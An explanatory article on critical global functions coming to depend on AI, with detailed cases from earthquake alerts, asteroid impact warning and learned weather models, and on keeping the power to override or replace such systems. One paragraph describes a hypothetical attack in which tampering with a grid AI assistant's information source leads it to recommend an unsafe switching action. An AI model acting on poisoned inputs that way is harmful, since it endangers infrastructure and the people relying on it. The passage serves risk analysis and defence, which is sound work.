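# Relying on AI for critical global functions: benefits, dependence, and keeping the power to override or replace it

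## What dependence on an AI system means

A global function is a service that many countries depend on at once, such as warning of asteroid impacts, forecasting the weather, balancing electricity supply and demand, or analysing financial risk. People have long done this work with conventional software, which follows rules a person wrote out. AI systems, which learn their rules from data, now do part of it. An AI system may do the job faster, more cheaply or better than earlier methods. The function may also come to depend on the AI system, in which case the institutions in charge must have a way to overrule the system or carry on without it.

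Suppose one automated system runs the tsunami warnings for a whole ocean, and it has sent nothing for a month. Nobody on the coast can tell whether there has been no dangerous wave or the system has broken, because a working system also sends nothing when there is no danger.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses many mobile phones to detect shaking and warn people before it reaches them. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, the service was live throughout but estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received the highest level of alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. The system sent 469 such alerts for this first earthquake. Half a million people got a lower-level notice, which is meant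 for light shaking and does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. Google said in 2023 that the system had "performed well", but reporters searched the affected towns for months and found nobody who had received the top-level alert before the first earthquake.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global function | A service on which many countries depend at once | Weather forecasting |
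| Delegation | Giving a system the task of advising, deciding or acting | A grid operator lets software propose which power plants to start |
| Dependence | The state in which a function would fail, or get much worse, without the system | A forecasting office has no other model left to run |
| Single point of failure | One component whose failure stops the whole function | The only data link between a telescope and the office that issues warnings |
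| Common-mode failure | One cause that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together | A faulty update reaches a server and its backup |
| Diverse redundancy | Two or more systems doing the same job by different methods, data or makers | A learned weather model runs beside one that solves the equations of physics |
| Silent failure | A failure that gives no sign | A warning never goes out |
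| Concentration | The reliance of many users on a few suppliers or one shared model | Fifty banks rate loans with the same model |
| Override | The ability of people to stop or reverse a particular decision in time to matter | A duty officer cancels a false alert before phones ring |
| Replacement | The ability to remove a system and run the function by other means | An agency drops a supplier's model and returns to its own |
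| Fallback | The other means: an older system, a rival system or trained people | Forecasters can still work from raw observations |
| Exit plan | A written and tested plan for leaving a supplier without interrupting the function | A grid operator rehearses the move to a second supplier every year |
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time | The newest model behind a leading chatbot |

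An institution can have the power to override an AI system's individual decisions without the power to replace the whole system, and vice versa. For example, a duty officer may be able to cancel any single alert but have no second system to switch to.

Silent failure is the hardest of these to picture, because people usually notice when a machine breaks. A clear example comes from the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, when the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The program was conventional software, not AI. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the program. If they had known, they could have asked neighbouring operators to watch the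 FirstEnergy system more closely.

### Degrees of delegation

The same system can be harmless or dangerous depending on what people let it do, so knowing that an institution "uses AI" is of little use without knowing how much it delegates. There are four degrees of delegation. A system that *informs* gives people facts or forecasts and leaves them to decide and act. A system that *recommends* also proposes an action, which happens only if a person agrees. A system that *acts unless stopped* carries out its proposal after a set time if nobody objects, even if nobody has looked at it. A system that *acts alone* proceeds without giving anyone a chance to object, and people learn of the action afterwards.

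Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. But a single scale hides differences between the parts of a job. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a system may do the first two alone while people still choose the action. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A forecaster who used to draw the map now checks one, which takes a different skill.

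*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more recent scale for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in software on someone's behalf. It sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over the work directly. An approver hears from the agent only in risky situations that someone specified beforehand, and an observer can only watch. The paper mainly argues that developers choose the level of autonomy and that an agent's capability does not determine it. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple task. If this is right, a better model is not in itself a reason to move a function from "recommends" to "acts unless stopped".

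The degree of dependence on paper can also differ from the degree in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who review a system's proposals can control it only if they have usable information, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way to alter what happens next. Otherwise their approval is little more than a formality. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, gives a hypothetical but realistic example. A grid operator uses an AI assistant from an outside vendor, and an attacker tampers with one of the assistant's information sources. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks procedurally normal. A control-room operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it, so the recommendation determines the action even though the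 assistant's formal role is only advisory.

### From reliance to dependence

Reliance means using a system because it is better than the alternatives, while dependence means the function can no longer manage without it. For example, an office that uses an AI forecast but still runs its older model every day relies on the AI, and it becomes dependent if it shuts the older model down and keeps no other backup. The forecasts may be just as good after the change, so their quality doesn't show whether the office is dependent. The test is how much worse the function would get, and for how long, if the system were gone tomorrow.

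Institutions can get from one state to the other by several routes, often without anyone deciding to:

- Staff leave. The people who once did the job retire, the institution hires no successors, and those who remain lose skill for want of practice.
- The institution retires its older systems. A fallback costs money every year, and each year without a failure makes the expense harder to defend. The data feeds and maintenance contracts go with it.
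- Volume grows beyond what people can handle. If a system processes a thousand cases where staff used to process ten, the institution starts accepting a thousand. Its staff may keep all their skill and still be unable to take the work back.
- Other systems come to rest on the first one. Once other programs read its output automatically, removing it means changing them as well, and some of them belong to other organisations.

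Training maintains people's skills, but it doesn't help when there are too many cases to handle by hand. For that, the institution would need either a second automated system or a rule about which cases to drop in an emergency.

Researchers have described how dependence on AI develops more often than they have measured it in institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that it develops through path dependence, with each decision to rely on AI making it slightly harder to act independently, until reversal may be practically impossible even when the risks have become plain. The paper does not establish how fast this happens. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes the immediate errors people make when they trust a system too much from a slower dependency, in which they lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves, but here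 it is discussing individual users. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. This is one person's judgement, though it is consistent with the routes described above.

Delegation does not automatically create dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. These protect against dependence only if they would work when needed. For example, an operator may have full legal and technical power to switch a system off but no replacement for it.

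### Failing together and failing in turn

In a common-mode failure, one cause directly disrupts two services, as when two warning centres run the same faulty program. In a spreading failure, the breakdown of one service causes the other to fail, as when the electricity goes out and telephone masts run out of battery some hours later. Sienicki and Sienicki make this distinction for infrastructure. They add that both kinds of failure can occur together, and that simultaneous failures do not by themselves prove that anything spread.

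Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, divide the shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the basic fault. The coupling factor is whatever the systems have in common that exposes them all to it, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. If a technician loads a wrong calibration table into both of a plant's pressure sensors, the wrong table is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor. (Engineers usually call the whole class "common-cause failure" and keep "common-mode" for a part of it; here "common-mode" covers both.)

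Shared AI models create a new link between infrastructure operators. Thapa and colleagues argue that when several operators build on one model, a single fault or attack upstream can reach all of them at once, even if they have no physical connection. They concede that there is still little empirical evidence on how AI failures spread between systems.

Diverse redundancy protects against common-mode failure. To protect against a spreading failure, an operator needs barriers and the ability to run for a while without its neighbours. An identical backup helps when a disk breaks, but much less when the fault is in the program, as operators in an Ohio control room found in 2003. According to the official report, quoted in eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home*, the main server failed at 14:41 and its software moved automatically to the backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and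 the backup failed 13 minutes later. The case had features of both common-mode and spreading failure, since one stalled program disabled two machines and the transfer carried the fault from one to the other.

### How much a second system helps

A hypothetical example shows how shared causes affect redundancy. A system that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If a second system is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, both are down only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. That is about 53 minutes a year, a hundredth of the time without service when there is only one system.

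Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures come from a cause that strikes both. Let p be the share of time that one system is down and b the fraction of failures with a shared cause. The chance that both are down is then

P = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers the two systems failing separately at the same time. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1 this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%. The second system now improves matters by a factor of about nine, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause. Adding further copies hardly changes this:

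| Systems, each down 1% of the time | No shared causes | b = 1% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88 hours a year | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| Two | 53 minutes | 1.7 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Three | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours |

Two systems that share 1% of their failures do far better than any number of systems that share 10%.

Reliability engineers call b the beta factor, after a model that K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 37-question checklist for estimating it in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. The results range from 1% to 10% for sensors and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that read them. An older checklist goes up to 30% for the worst designs, at which point the second system in the example would cut failures by a factor of only three. The method is rough because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every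 system, and critics find the checklist's scores arbitrary. Its ranges come from industrial equipment, and two AI models trained on much the same data could share a far larger part of their errors.

The time between tests also matters for silent failures, because a hidden fault remains until a test finds it. If λ is the rate of hidden faults in one system, τ is the time between tests, and b is the share of faults that affect both systems at once, the average chance that two systems have both failed when needed is roughly [(1 − b)λτ]²/3 + bλτ/2. With one hidden fault every ten years, b at 10% and yearly tests, this is about 0.8%. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.04%.

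Designers can lower b by choosing different makers, methods and data, as with the separate American and European systems that calculate the risk of asteroid impacts. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid such diversity because mixed equipment is more complex and makes maintenance mistakes more likely.

### Three questions for every case

When people hand any function to an AI system, they need to know what they gain, what fails if the system fails, and who could override or replace it and how fast.

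Google's earthquake alerts are one example. Software detects earthquakes and sends the alerts, and people revise it between earthquakes; the BBC does not say how much of that software is AI. The service operates in 98 countries, often where there is no other warning system, and in those places a failure leaves people with no warning. Google describes the service as a supplement to national systems, but Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, wondered whether some places would decide not to build their own because Google was already doing it. With at most 35 seconds to spare, no official could realistically step in to correct a wrong estimate. Google changed the algorithm afterwards, and in a simulation of the same earthquake the revised version produced ten million top-level alerts. The public waited more than two years for an account of what had gone wrong. A government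 without a seismic warning network would have to build one before it could replace the service.

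## Asteroid impact warning

Astronomers search for asteroids that come near the Earth, work out their orbits and warn governments if one may hit. In August 2025 they knew of 38,791 near-Earth asteroids, and the European Space Agency (ESA) listed 1,800 objects with some chance of impact, usually a tiny one (ESA Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, *Newsletter August 2025*, 2025). Unlike Google's earthquake alerts, which the company runs from end to end, asteroid warning involves several agencies that calculate the same risk with separate programs, though they all take their data from one office in Massachusetts. Conventional software does most of the work, with little use of AI, and people decide what to tell the public.

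### From telescope to public warning

Survey telescopes photograph a patch of sky several times in a night, and software looks for dots that move against the stars. A detection usually consists of three or four measured positions of the same dot. ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey with telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa, can scan the whole sky in one night.

The survey sends these positions to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which works under the International Astronomical Union. Spoto (2025), in *Minor Planet Center Updates*, describes it as the only place in the world that receives and distributes such measurements, and says it has 14 staff. It received 47.4 million observations in 2025, according to the December issue of its *Newsletter* (Minor Planet Center, 2025). The Center posts newly found objects that move fast or look unusual on its public NEO Confirmation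 Page so that other observatories can look for them again. In 2025, 6,331 objects appeared there, and the Center designated 5,013 of them as new. Software assigns the designation if an object passes a long series of checks, and otherwise staff assign it.

Impact-monitoring programs then use the Center's data to calculate whether the object could hit the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues official warnings. According to *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard* (Drury, Gianotto and colleagues, 2026), it does so only for objects larger than 10 metres with an impact probability above 1%. For objects below either threshold, ESA and NASA just publish what they know.

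On the scale of delegation set out earlier, the software mostly informs. It acts alone when it emails an alert to astronomers, who decide whether to point a telescope. It doesn't warn the public.

### How software calculates the chance of an impact

Six numbers describe an asteroid's orbit. Every measured position is slightly wrong, so many different orbits fit the same observations. Astronomers call each of these orbits a "virtual asteroid". If 100,000 virtual asteroids fit equally well and 200 of them hit the Earth on a certain date, the chance of an impact on that date is 0.2%.

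The simplest method is to draw virtual asteroids at random, follow each one into the future and count the hits. Vavilov and Hestroffer (2025), in *NEOForCE*, explain why this is too slow for rare impacts. If P is the true probability and n the number of orbits, the typical error of the estimate is

σ = √(P(1 − P)/n)

When a small impact probability P is estimated from n randomly sampled orbits, the error as a share of P is about 1/√(nP). Reducing that error to roughly 30% takes about 10/P orbits, which is about 330 for a probability of 3% but 100 million for a probability of one in ten million (10⁻⁷). About 15,000 known asteroids come close enough to the Earth's orbit to need a full check, so random sampling at the 10⁻⁷ level would mean following 1.5 trillion orbits.

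Operational systems use only a few thousand orbits per asteroid. The range of possible orbits is usually long and thin, because astronomers know the asteroid's path much better than its position along that path. NEOForCE, a new system from the Paris Observatory, places 5,001 virtual asteroids along this long direction and follows each for up to 100 years. It calculates a banana-shaped region of possible positions around each one and looks for dates when the Earth comes near that region. It then adjusts the starting orbit up to ten times to try to find one that hits the Earth. The impact probability depends on how well that orbit fits the observations.

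This doesn't work for an object that somebody discovered twenty minutes ago. Its few positions show where it is in the sky and how fast it moves across it, but hardly constrain its distance or how fast it is approaching. Meerkat, ESA's system for such cases, tries a grid of 160 × 160 combinations of distance and approach speed. It fits an orbit to each, follows it for 30 days, and calculates

impact score = total weight of the combinations that hit the Earth ÷ total weight of all combinations

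Combinations that match the observations better get more weight. The weight also depends on an assumption about how asteroids are distributed in space, and Drury and colleagues note that the choice of assumption significantly affects the results.

These programs all calculate orbits using the laws of gravity and standard statistics, and nobody trained them on examples. An expert can trace a wrong answer back to an observation, an assumption or an error in the code. People still make judgements within the calculation, such as how far to trust each observatory. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) examines this choice by sorting the observations of one threatening asteroid into three groups, changing their weights and recalculating the chance of impact.

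### Where machine learning is used

Machine learning helps at the start of the process, when surveys search their images for asteroids. Satellites, cosmic rays and reflections from bright stars leave marks that can resemble a moving asteroid. A neural network trained on examples of real asteroids and these marks can filter out many false candidates.

Astronomers look at the candidates that pass the filter, the Minor Planet Center checks them again, and other telescopes try to find the object. These checks usually catch false candidates, because the other telescopes find nothing. A real asteroid that the filter rejects gets none of these checks. The survey may catch it on another night, but if it doesn't, nothing reveals the mistake.

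The case for more automation rests mainly on the amount of data. The Minor Planet Center has been receiving 40 to 50 million observations a year from all sources. Spoto expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025 and has an 8.4-metre telescope and a 3,200-megapixel camera, to send it about 250 million a year. He expects another 200 million a year from NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope starting in 2028. On one night in February 2026, the Rubin team submitted about 20,000 candidate discoveries, and the Center processed all of them, according to the Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2026). Rubin had discovered more than 11,000 asteroids by April, according to Rubin Observatory's *Users Committee Report (2026A; April 27)* (2026).

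Fourteen people can't examine such numbers by hand. This is dependence through volume, and it arises with conventional software as much as with AI.

### Several systems for the same calculation

At least seven systems now calculate impact risks:

| Task | System | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts over the next century or so | Sentry-II | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| | CLOMON2 | NEODyS, a service based in Italy |
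| | Aegis | ESA |
| Impacts within days | Scout | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| | Meerkat | ESA |
| | NEOScan | NEODyS |
| | An internal system | Minor Planet Center |

A survey in Arizona found an asteroid about a metre across on 4 September 2024, and within minutes all the warning systems put the chance of an impact at about 20% (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, *Newsletter September 2024*, 2024). Less than an hour after the alert, new observations from another observatory confirmed that the asteroid would hit. It hit the atmosphere near the Philippines that day.

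Meerkat began operating in 2021 and has sent alerts for seven asteroids that hit the Earth. Drury and colleagues give the times:

| Asteroid | Approximate size | Score in first impact alert | Alert to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 EB5 | 1–3 m | 100% | 1 h |
| 2022 WJ1 | 0.5–1 m | 21% | 2 h 51 min |
| 2023 CX1 | 1–2 m | 100% | 5 h 26 min |
| 2024 BX1 | 1–2 m | 100% | 1 h 56 min |
| 2024 RW1 | 1–2 m | 20% | 9 h 52 min |
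| 2024 UQ | 1–2 m | 99.8% | Alert came 8 h 50 min after impact |
| 2024 XA1 | 0.5–2 m | 100% | 8 h 25 min |

The record is good, but it covers only harmless objects, and one of the seven alerts came after the impact. An ATLAS telescope photographed 2024 UQ about two hours before it hit the Pacific, but the asteroid's positions did not reach the confirmation page until after it had hit. Meerkat then calculated the impact within minutes.

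Since ESA introduced version 2.0, Meerkat has taken 56 seconds on average to issue an alert. ESA runs two identical copies so operators can switch to the second if the first has trouble. An error in the program would be in both copies. Scout and NEOScan protect better against such an error because different people wrote them.

ESA also guards against Meerkat failing without anyone noticing. One script checks that Meerkat's components are running. Another compares the number of objects in Meerkat with the number in Scout, and sends staff an email and a phone message if something is wrong. This comparison would detect that Meerkat had stopped loading new objects, but not a fault at the Minor Planet Center that removed the same objects from both systems.

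False alarms also occur. When observations span only a few minutes, they fit almost any distance, and the impact score can be too high. Between October 2024 and August 2025, one object with a score of 100% turned out not to exist, and another with 67% disappeared before anyone could confirm its orbit. Meerkat now puts a warning at the top of the email when the observations span less than six minutes.

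The long-range systems need a different test, because an impact forecast for 2085 can't be checked against the outcome for decades. Vavilov and Hestroffer compared NEOForCE with Sentry-II on five asteroids, using the same orbits and uncertainty estimates for both. The two systems mostly agreed on possible impacts with a probability above one in ten million. But for asteroid 2023 DO, NEOForCE found a possible impact on 23 March 2085 that Sentry-II did not report, with a probability of about one in 560,000. For 2008 JL3, it found another that Sentry-II did not report, in April 2109, with a probability of about one in 790,000. Sentry-II also reported some possible impacts that NEOForCE missed, most of them less likely.

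The hardest case was 2000 SG344, which approaches the Earth so slowly that small differences in its orbit lead to many possible encounters. Sentry-II listed 300 possible impacts and NEOForCE listed 1,363, but the counts were much closer for impacts with a probability above one in a million, at 138 and 172. The impacts missing from Sentry-II's list are all very unlikely, but they show why a second method is useful. With Sentry-II alone, astronomers would have had no reason to ask about March 2085. The test could not reveal errors in the data, since both systems started from NASA's orbits.

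### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The most serious alert in two decades began on 27 December 2024, when the ATLAS telescope in Chile photographed an asteroid later measured at 53 to 67 metres across. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) describe what followed in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. ATLAS reported four positions about three hours after the first image. Observatories in Arizona, Japan and Australia added more, and the Minor Planet Center announced the object as 2024 YR4 within 12 hours of its discovery. Aegis, Sentry and NEODyS then identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

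The probability rose for weeks, although the asteroid's orbit had not changed. Suppose the observations place its crossing point somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth, about 12,800 kilometres wide, is on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

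By 27 January 2025 the real impact probability had passed 1%, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification of a potential impact. The asteroid was already so faint that only larger telescopes could provide useful positions. Astronomers remeasured the early images, where a small correction would most affect the calculated orbit, and the ATLAS team found an older image from 25 December. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. The network then helped observatories share their schedules so that they could check one another's measurements without wasting time on the largest telescopes.

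The probability of an impact with the Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. By 23 February, new observations had ruled it out. Software recalculated the risk each time data arrived, but the estimate fell because people obtained better measurements.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, and debris from the impact could endanger satellites. The asteroid had become too faint for ground-based telescopes to observe until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated that it would pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. Three groups within the team measured the images separately and obtained consistent positions. The new orbit also rules out any impact with the Earth over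 the next 100 years.

Two independent researchers had used old images to predict that the asteroid would miss the Moon, while the official chance of a lunar impact was still 4%. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched archives by eye and found faint marks in images from 2016 that matched a possible orbit of the asteroid. A survey at Palomar in California had taken those images but not released them, and its team gave the two researchers access. If the marks show the asteroid, it will pass about 22,000 kilometres from the Moon's centre, which agrees with the Webb result.

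### A spacecraft mistaken for an asteroid

On 6 July 2024 the automated warning systems of both ESA and NASA flagged ESA's Juice spacecraft as an unknown object, apparently about 50 metres across, on a path close to the Earth and the Moon. Juice was returning to use the gravity of both on its way to Jupiter.

ESA explained the mistake the following month. Astronomers estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness, assuming that it is fairly dark rock, but Juice's large solar panels reflect far more light. At a given distance, brightness depends on area multiplied by reflectivity, so if an object reflects four times as much light per square metre as expected, astronomers will estimate that it is twice as wide as it really is.

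Having two agencies did not prevent this harmless common-mode failure, because both systems treated the object as rock. Astronomers were able to identify the spacecraft and confirm that it posed no danger because the systems had issued an alert that people could check.

### One AI system in charge

A single AI system could run the whole process, from searching the images to issuing the warning. It would save almost no time on calculating impacts, because Meerkat already does this in less than a minute. Meerkat is idle for an average of 20.5 hours a day because there is no new data to process.

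The steps before the calculation take longer. If the positions of 2024 UQ had reached the confirmation page within minutes, the warning could have come well over an hour before impact. Faster image processing might achieve this. An AI system could also assign telescopes as soon as an uncertain object appeared, instead of leaving observatories to coordinate by message.

AI may help most with archive searches. In 2004, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid Apophis an almost 3% chance of hitting the Earth, but the alert ended within days because they found it in older images. Deen and Lam spent January to April 2025 on their search for 2024 YR4. A system that could search every archive in an hour might end some alerts before they became news. These are reasons to automate particular tasks and have people check the results, which doesn't require one system to control the entire service. No system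 could have made up for the observations that the full moon prevented in February 2025.

The main argument against a single system is that when it misses an asteroid, there may be no sign beforehand that it has failed. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,600 people. No telescope had spotted it, so the days before looked the same as days with no asteroid approaching. Confirmed impactors are so rare that a lack of alerts is very weak evidence of whether a system works. Meerkat has detected seven in about five years, or roughly one every eight or nine months. If staff judged it only by those alerts, it could be broken for most of a year before they became suspicious. When the alarm program stalled in the Ohio control room in 2003, staff there at least received telephone calls from outside suggesting that something was wrong.

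Today astronomers can detect some failures by comparing systems. Scout shows how many objects Meerkat should have, and NEOForCE finds possible impacts that Sentry-II leaves out. Replacing these systems with a single AI would end such comparisons unless somebody kept the older programs running. Comparing two copies of the same model would not be an adequate substitute, because both could fail from the same cause (see the arithmetic on shared causes). A learned system would also be hard to test on real cases, because astronomers have discovered so few asteroids before they hit the Earth.

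The world currently relies on Meerkat but does not depend on it, because three other systems would still watch for imminent impacts if ESA switched it off. People can also override its output, because a Meerkat alert does not automatically trigger an IAWN warning.

### The data hub as a single point of failure

The Minor Planet Center has no such substitute. In July 2023 its *Newsletter* (2023) announced that electrical contractors would cut power to the Center's processing servers from 09:00 to 19:00 UTC on 8 July. During those ten hours, the Center would continue to receive and store observations but not process or publish them.

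All four systems for imminent impacts get new objects from the Center's confirmation page, so during the outage they could all have been working perfectly and still have received none. The check that compares Meerkat with Scout would not have detected the problem, because both would have been missing the same data. In each of the six cases where Meerkat gave a useful warning, the alert came less than ten hours before the impact. An outage of this length at the wrong time could have prevented any one of those warnings.

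The Center reduced the risk by announcing the outage in advance and scheduling special bulletins for shortly before and after it. It could not prepare this way for an unexpected failure. The Center does ask outside users to report when the queue of proposed matches between old and new observations stops shrinking for hours or days, because the program may have stalled.

On 12 November 2025 the Minor Planet Center moved to a new system that uses Amazon's cloud to receive and process observations, according to the November issue of its *Newsletter* (2025). Spoto had listed better protection against power cuts as one reason for moving the intake there. The Center also has backup infrastructure, and other institutions can keep copies of its database. Those copies would preserve past observations in an emergency, but another institution would still have to start accepting new observations from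 every observatory and publishing them within minutes.

More services are coming to depend on the Center. Rubin's alerts now rely on its confirmation to identify objects in the Solar System, a match that Rubin's own software used to make directly. In February 2026, some of Rubin's submissions were still waiting in the Center's queues, according to Rubin Observatory's *Rubin Solar System February 2026 Updates* (2026). Replacing the impact calculations with AI would not change this dependence. A second office able to receive and publish observations would reduce it, even if both offices used only conventional software.

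## Weather forecasting with learned models

Learned models already produce official weather forecasts every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, has run one since February 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run AI models since December 2025. Both also still run their older models, which solve the equations of physics. The learned models are often more accurate and need far less computing, but those in official service still get their training data and the starting point of every forecast from physics-based systems. This dependence matters because a government looking for savings might want to close the older models.

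### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which forecasters call the analysis. Satellites, aircraft, buoys and ground stations leave gaps, so software combines their measurements with the previous short-term forecast. Suppose that forecast gives 12°C for a village, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 10°C, with a typical error of 1°C. Averaging the two values, each weighted by one over its squared error, gives 10.4°C. ECMWF's software does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once, using about 60 million observations, according to ECMWF (2025).

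The model then divides the atmosphere into a grid, with points about 9 kilometres apart in ECMWF's case, and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how conditions change over a short time step. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. Because the analysis is never exact, ECMWF also runs many forecasts, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 forecasts have rain in a town, the chance of rain there is about 30%.

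A learned model replaces only the second stage. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead:

x(t + 6 h) = F(x(t), x(t − 6 h))

The network's output becomes the input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. ECMWF trained the network on its recent analyses and on ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather from decades of observations and a physics-based model. ECMWF did not program the laws of physics into the network. It later added limits that rule out impossible values such as negative rainfall, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these substantially improved the precipitation forecasts.

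### The models in official service

ECMWF launched its learned model, AIFS, on 25 February 2025, which at first produced a single forecast per run. ECMWF said AIFS beat the best physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, with gains of up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts per run followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). In a later presentation, ECMWF (2026) compared the gain in accuracy to that from ten years of research on physics-based models.

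NOAA launched three models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA made the first, AIGFS, by adapting a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs, according to agency figures in Jacobs's *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. The second, AIGEFS, is an ensemble of 31 forecasts. It uses 9% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart and stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer, according to NOAA figures that Unofficial Networks (2025) repeats.

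The third model, HGEFS, combines the learned ensemble with the physics-based one. It consistently beat both in NOAA's first tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). This is a practical reason to keep the physics-based ensemble, even though the learned one takes less computing power.

The savings in energy and computing are smaller than they look. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told reporters that the US figures leave out the energy used in training. Both kinds of model also need an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which takes a great deal of computing to produce. The physics-based forecasts are also more detailed. Their grid spacing is 9 kilometres, compared with 28 for AIFS when it started, which gives them about ten times as many points on the map.

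ECMWF replaced both versions of AIFS with a second generation on 12 May 2026. The new version also forecasts ocean waves, and its errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based model, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. ECMWF tentatively planned a third generation for the last quarter of 2026 but had not settled its configuration. In Britain, physics-based models are still the basis for both the forecasts and the severe weather warnings, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*. The Met Office is using Google's WeatherNext 3 only in experiments.

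At ECMWF and NOAA, AI therefore calculates one of two parallel sets of forecasts. Conventional software calculates the other and does the analysis for both. The learned models' output only informs forecasters' decisions about what to tell the public.

### Storms missing from the training data

The worst storm a learned model has to forecast may be stronger than anything in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this case by removing strong storms from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 used to train FourCastNet, an early learned model. Lower air pressure at the centre of a cyclone means a stronger storm, so they deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to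 5.

For comparison, the researchers made another training set of the same size by deleting samples at random while keeping the strong storms. They made two more sets, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and the other without those in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five training sets, which included the complete data, and tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

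The networks trained with strong storms forecast the strengthening of these cyclones fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast the strengthening. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the first group had the pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the second group had the storm weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, with the pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. People in the storm's path who relied on the second group's forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

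A weather service that checked only average scores would have missed this failure. The networks trained without strong storms predicted the cyclones' tracks about as well as the others did, and scored about as well on everyday weather around the world.

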